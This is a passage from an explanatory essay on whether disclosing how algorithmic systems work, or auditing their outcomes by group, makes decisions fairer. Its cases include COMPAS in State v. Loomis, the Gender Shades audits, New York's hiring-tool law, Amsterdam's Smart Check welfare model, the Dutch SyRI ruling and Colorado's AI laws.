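The right CK used applies only to automated decisions, but a credit bureau cannot avoid it merely by leaving the final step to a customer. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it. If Dana's loan officer properly reviewed her application and used the score as one factor among several, however, the bank could argue that Article 22 did not apply.

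Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The system must be in a "high-risk" category, such as credit scoring, recruitment or welfare, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human is involved, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

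Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that an amending law of July 2026 kept that date. The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and hiring to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, identifies the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so a company such as a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system in the legal sense and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86.

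People may also not know that they can ask for an explanation. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems have a duty to inform people when such a system is involved in decisions about them. That duty is among the postponed rules. Article 86 is at most four months old, so it is too early to tell whether it makes any decisions fairer.

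### A defendant who could not see the method

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from a program called COMPAS that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited them and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis could see the scores, but the program's developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it calculated them. He argued that he therefore could not check whether the judge had relied on accurate information.

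In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's appeal against the use of software-generated risk scores in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the data behind the scores, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. Checking the data lets a defendant correct a wrong date of birth but not challenge the weight that the formula gives to age.

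The formula's secrecy also affected an argument about discrimination. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, and disclosing the formula would have settled this. The court ruled without seeing the formula. It held that using sex was acceptable if it made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

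The court ordered that judges receive written warnings with the scores, rather than that defendants receive the method. The warnings include the facts that the formula is secret and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether the scores exaggerate the risk posed by minority offenders. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The warning about minorities resembles the disclosures in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, but it contains no figures, so even a judge who takes it seriously cannot tell how far to discount a score. Disclosing the formula would not have provided those figures either, because it contains no error rates.

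### One letter and many letters

An explanation sent to one person cannot reveal a pattern across a group, even if it is complete and true. Suppose two banks each have 1,000 minority and 1,000 majority applicants, and each refuses 500 people because of their postcodes. Bank A refuses 400 minority applicants and 100 majority applicants, while Bank B refuses 250 of each. A refused applicant would get the same letter from either bank, because the banks differ only in who else they refuse.

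Supporters of individual explanations can reply that advocates or courts could collect the letters explaining decisions and use them as evidence, so that no one person would have to find a pattern of bias alone. The GDPR helps by allowing non-profit organisations to bring complaints on people's behalf.

However, letters collected from volunteers can be misleading. Suppose an advice centre asks people to bring in their refusal letters. A quarter of the applicants Bank A refused do so in every group. At Bank B, minority applicants are more suspicious of the bank and more likely to respond, so they make up a larger share of the letters than of the bank's refusals.

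| | Bank A: minority | Bank A: majority | Bank B: minority | Bank B: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused because of postcode | 400 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Share who bring their letters | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Letters the centre receives | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |

The centre ends up with identical piles, although only Bank A refuses the two groups at different rates. The centre would have good grounds to ask for both banks to be investigated, but not to accuse either.

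In 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to request their records from the German credit bureau SCHUFA and donate copies. Journalists who analysed more than 2,000 of these records found people whom SCHUFA rated as an increased risk even though it held nothing negative about them. Because the donors had volunteered, the journalists could not tell how common this was in the population.

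A court or regulator can avoid the problem by ordering a bank to hand over every refusal letter, along with each applicant's group. The reasons in the letters can then help explain a gap in approval rates, which the rates alone cannot do. Suppose Bank A also refuses 100 people in each group for other reasons, so it approves 50% of minority applicants and 80% of majority applicants. The full set of letters would show that refusals over postcodes account for the entire 30-point gap.

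From 2018, a federal rule required larger American mortgage lenders to report their reasons for refusing home loans, together with applicants' race and sex. But the reasons are broad categories, such as credit history or debt relative to income, so a refusal based on an applicant's postcode could be recorded only as "other". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had planned to collect reasons for refusing small-business loans too, in a dataset that also covers the owners' race and sex. On 1 May 2026 it dropped the reasons from that plan, saying this was part of removing unnecessary burdens on lenders.

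## Whether publication and outside audits have changed systems

Publishing a gap between groups in a system's results makes the system fairer only if whoever runs it then changes it. The best evidence that publication can lead to such changes comes from an audit of face-analysis software.

### Gender Shades

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify people in photographs as male or female. The researchers used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared errors by gender and skin tone. They didn't need access to the code, because the companies let any paying developer submit photographs and get results. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

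Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. All three companies released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the results and the other two after about 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, in percentage points.

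| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7% |

The named companies clearly improved, but it is less certain that the audit was the cause, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's gap might have fallen from, say, 50 points to 31 without any publicity, which would mean the whole industry was improving. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name. However, IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention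 to.

Amazon's later record strengthens the case, since it too updated its software after the 2019 study named it. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several programs on photographs of celebrities and found a gap of 0.5 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which neither of the earlier audits had tested. Because the photographs were different, Amazon's result cannot be compared directly with its earlier gap of 31.4 points. The new photographs also make it less likely that the companies had merely tuned their software to the first set.

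The improvement was narrow, however. *Saving Face* found large gaps in other tasks, even at the companies that had fixed their gaps in telling men from women, and suggests that audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks covered in published audits. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

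A company can also make its results look better by choosing what to count. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.5% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

*Gender Shades* disclosed outcomes, and the companies changed their systems without saying much about how those systems worked. IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of training data but gave few details. IBM also built a new collection of faces from photographs on Flickr without asking the people in them, so its attempt to treat one group better compromised other people's privacy.

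A smaller accuracy gap between groups in guessing people's sex does not by itself change who gets a job or a loan. The companies made a more consequential change in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to the police. Campaigners and politicians had been citing the audit for two years, but the companies acted just after mass protests over racism in the United States, and nobody can say how much the audit contributed.

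### New York's law on hiring tools

Buolamwini and Gebru chose to audit the companies, whereas New York City requires employers to arrange their own audits. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have the software tested by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

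The summary must give selection rates by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, along with an impact ratio, which is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The combinations can show a disparity that the separate comparisons miss. Suppose 100 candidates from each of four groups apply, and a tool selects 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 36 Black women. The selection rate is 43% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.86, and the ratio by race is the same. Both ratios are above four-fifths, but the ratio for Black women is 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72.

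This discloses outcomes without explaining them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law also doesn't require tests for age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that an audit may leave out some past data, such as data from a particular period, if the summary discloses this. The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the system and what evidence to collect.

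Few employers have published anything. In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses one the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

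Employers with poor results also have a motive not to publish them, because a rejected candidate's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation for not publishing, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, but the employer is fined only if the city discovers the omission.

The city has rarely detected violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer protection agency had found one. According to the comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx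 (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble finding employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the law is still in force and that the agency has committed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. So far, the law mainly shows that a duty to publish can fail before anyone reads the results. It provides little evidence on whether employers would fix a tool after publishing a bad ratio.

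### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam went much further than the New York law requires. After the childcare benefits scandal, the city wanted to show that it could check welfare applications with software and still treat people fairly. It built a model called Smart Check to decide which applications needed investigation, a decision caseworkers made by judgement. An investigation can involve demands for bank statements and home visits, so wrongly selected applicants are burdened even if they eventually get the money.

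Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that learns a separate curve for each input, such as an applicant's assets, and adds up the values. It used 15 inputs. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, an outside data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the city's welfare model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A council of 15 people representing welfare recipients objected. The city dropped some inputs in response, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to abandon the project. Amsterdam also gave journalists the code, the documents and several versions of the model. It could not legally share applicants'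 records, so the journalists sent tests for the city to run, and the city returned the totals for each group.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
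| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city gave the second row the most weight because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The last row shows the opposite pattern for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, with flags on Dutch applicants more often mistaken.

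The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly selecting women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the city gave some training records more weight than others. Suppose past investigators found a problem with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. A model trained on these records will learn to link traits that are more common among non-Western applicants with a higher risk of a problem. Counting each of the 60 non-Western cases with a problem as about 0.83 of a case, and each of the 40 without one as 1.25, makes both groups add up to 50. Swapping the two weights for Western applicants also gives 50 of each, so nationality no longer predicts a problem in the training data.

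In tests, the city's correction for nationality made the two groups' shares of wrongly flagged people almost equal, and the model seemed better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. But the city had corrected only for nationality and had not checked how the model treated parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction made this worse.

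In mid-2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was again biased, but against different groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

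Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. Over half the training records came from applications that deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all applicants. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance may explain part of the gap between women and men. Suppose half the applicants were women, giving 800 people in each group, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that a pilot of this size could not measure the bias precisely. The project's manager wanted about another year of testing and admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

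In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that continuing to use a model that showed "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The model's weak performance also removed the main argument for keeping it. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

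Amsterdam disclosed both process and outcomes, but the bias showed up in the outcomes each time. Although everyone could read the model's curves, none of the experts who approved it foresaw that women would do worse in the pilot. The journalists published their investigation in 2025, long after the city had dropped the model, so it did not cause that decision. Still, Groot Wassink knew that the council could question him about the results, and the city had already opened its files to reporters.

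It is also unclear whether applicants are now treated more fairly. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its own analysis found that they are biased against women and Dutch citizens, as Smart Check was in the pilot. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

### Public registers and the SyRI judgment

Amsterdam also described Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a website that opened in 2022 and lets anyone look up the algorithms that public bodies use. The register's *Researchworthiness* entry is a good example of process disclosure, listing the kinds of data the model used, the checks it went through and the role of staff. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after stopping the pilot. The entry marks the model as out of use, but still presents it as treating groups more equally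 than caseworkers do and as better at choosing applications to investigate. It omits the pilot's results, which contradicted or cast doubt on both claims.

Misleading entries in an algorithm register may not be deliberate. Officials write them when they launch a system and have little reason to update them after it fails. If the register required dated error rates by group, readers could at least tell when a claim was old.

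Britain's algorithm register received few entries at first. In 2021 the government introduced a standard form for describing public-sector algorithms, and in 2024 it made the form compulsory for central departments. That November, *The Guardian* reported that the register contained only nine systems, none of them from the Home Office, the police or the welfare system. More have appeared since.

The following month, the newspaper reported that an internal test of a British program for detecting suspicious benefit claims had found differences in treatment by age, disability, marital status and nationality. This evidence of unfairness came from an outcome audit that campaigners had obtained through a freedom of information request, not from the register.

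New York City's annual list of the algorithms its agencies use has a similar weakness, because it relies on the agencies to report their own tools. A state audit criticised this in 2026 (City & State New York, 2026). The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, though that does not show that any tool became fairer.

Keeping a system secret can sometimes lead a court to rule against it. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch program that combined records from many government agencies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods and refused to publish the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European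 Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the program worked. The court noted a risk of discrimination against people in those neighbourhoods and could not verify that the government had dealt with it.

The government did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI. The judges had not found that the program was biased, since they had seen neither the model nor its results by group. The ruling shows that a court can make openness a condition of using a system, which gives an agency a strong reason to disclose, but it leaves open whether disclosing SyRI's model would have made its selections fairer.

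### Colorado's law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law would have required developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". A business could support its claim to have taken reasonable care by assessing each system's impact, reviewing it every year for discrimination and publishing a statement about how it managed the risk. A business that discovered discrimination would also have had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days.

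Colorado's AI law combined process disclosure with a duty to examine outcomes, and directed the most important information to someone with the power to act on it. The duties were to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to 30 June. In April, after Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

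On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement law, which the Colorado General Assembly summarises in *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and focuses on informing people. From 1 January 2027, a business must give notice when it uses a system that materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. That person can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. They cannot demand that opinions, predictions or scores be corrected, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

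Suppose Dana's bank operated in Colorado. Under the 2024 law, its annual review should have revealed the gap in approval rates, and the bank would have had to report any discrimination it found. Under the new law, it would have to describe to Dana how the score contributed to her refusal. She could correct a wrong postcode, but the formula would still deduct 120 points for the right one.

Developers must still give businesses documentation on intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, and both developers and businesses must keep records for three years. The documentation and records could help an investigator, but only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

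At the start of December 2026, neither version of Colorado's law had yet imposed its main duties. The attorney general's office had published draft rules in October and told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a delay of at least a year after the final rules. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules. The federal government remained hostile to the original approach. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reports that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after the ban was repealed.

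Colorado therefore provides no evidence about whether either kind of disclosure makes decisions fairer. But it shows that a legislature under pressure may drop the duty to look for discrimination while keeping the duty to explain.

### What the successful cases share

The table includes SyRI because a government ended it, although nobody had measured its bias.

| Case | What became public | Who acted | What changed |
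|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Outcomes | The companies it named | Much smaller error-rate gaps in one task |
| Local Law 144 | Outcomes, from a few employers | The city agency, rarely | No clear effect on hiring tools |
| Smart Check | Process and outcomes | The city | The city dropped the model and returned to biased caseworkers |
| Dutch and British registers | Mostly process | No clear case of anyone acting on an entry | No clear effect on fairness |
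| SyRI | Neither the model nor its results | A court | The government stopped using it |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Nothing, as it never took effect | The legislature | A replacement centred on notices |

*Gender Shades* is the clearest success, and the study of the hospital software that predicted cost is another. In both cases, outside researchers measured a specific gap between groups, and the result reached developers who could change the product for all its users at once. Neither success depended on the company reporting its own failings or on the people affected working out what had gone wrong. Correcting the hospital software's prediction target was the only step that required knowing how the system worked.

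The developers also had something to gain from fixing their systems. The named face-analysis companies sold competing products, and fixing the errors for darker-skinned women made those products more accurate overall. The hospital software became better at its intended task of finding sick patients. Amsterdam's attempt to correct Smart Check brought no lasting benefit, and the city gave up.

These examples probably make audits look more effective than they are, because people write about the ones that led to change. They are also least useful for judging cases where fairness costs money. Dana's postcode helps predict default, so dropping the penalty could leave the bank with more bad loans. Publishing its approval rates might embarrass the bank, but the bank would have a weaker motive than Microsoft or IBM to change its formula unless a regulator could force it to.
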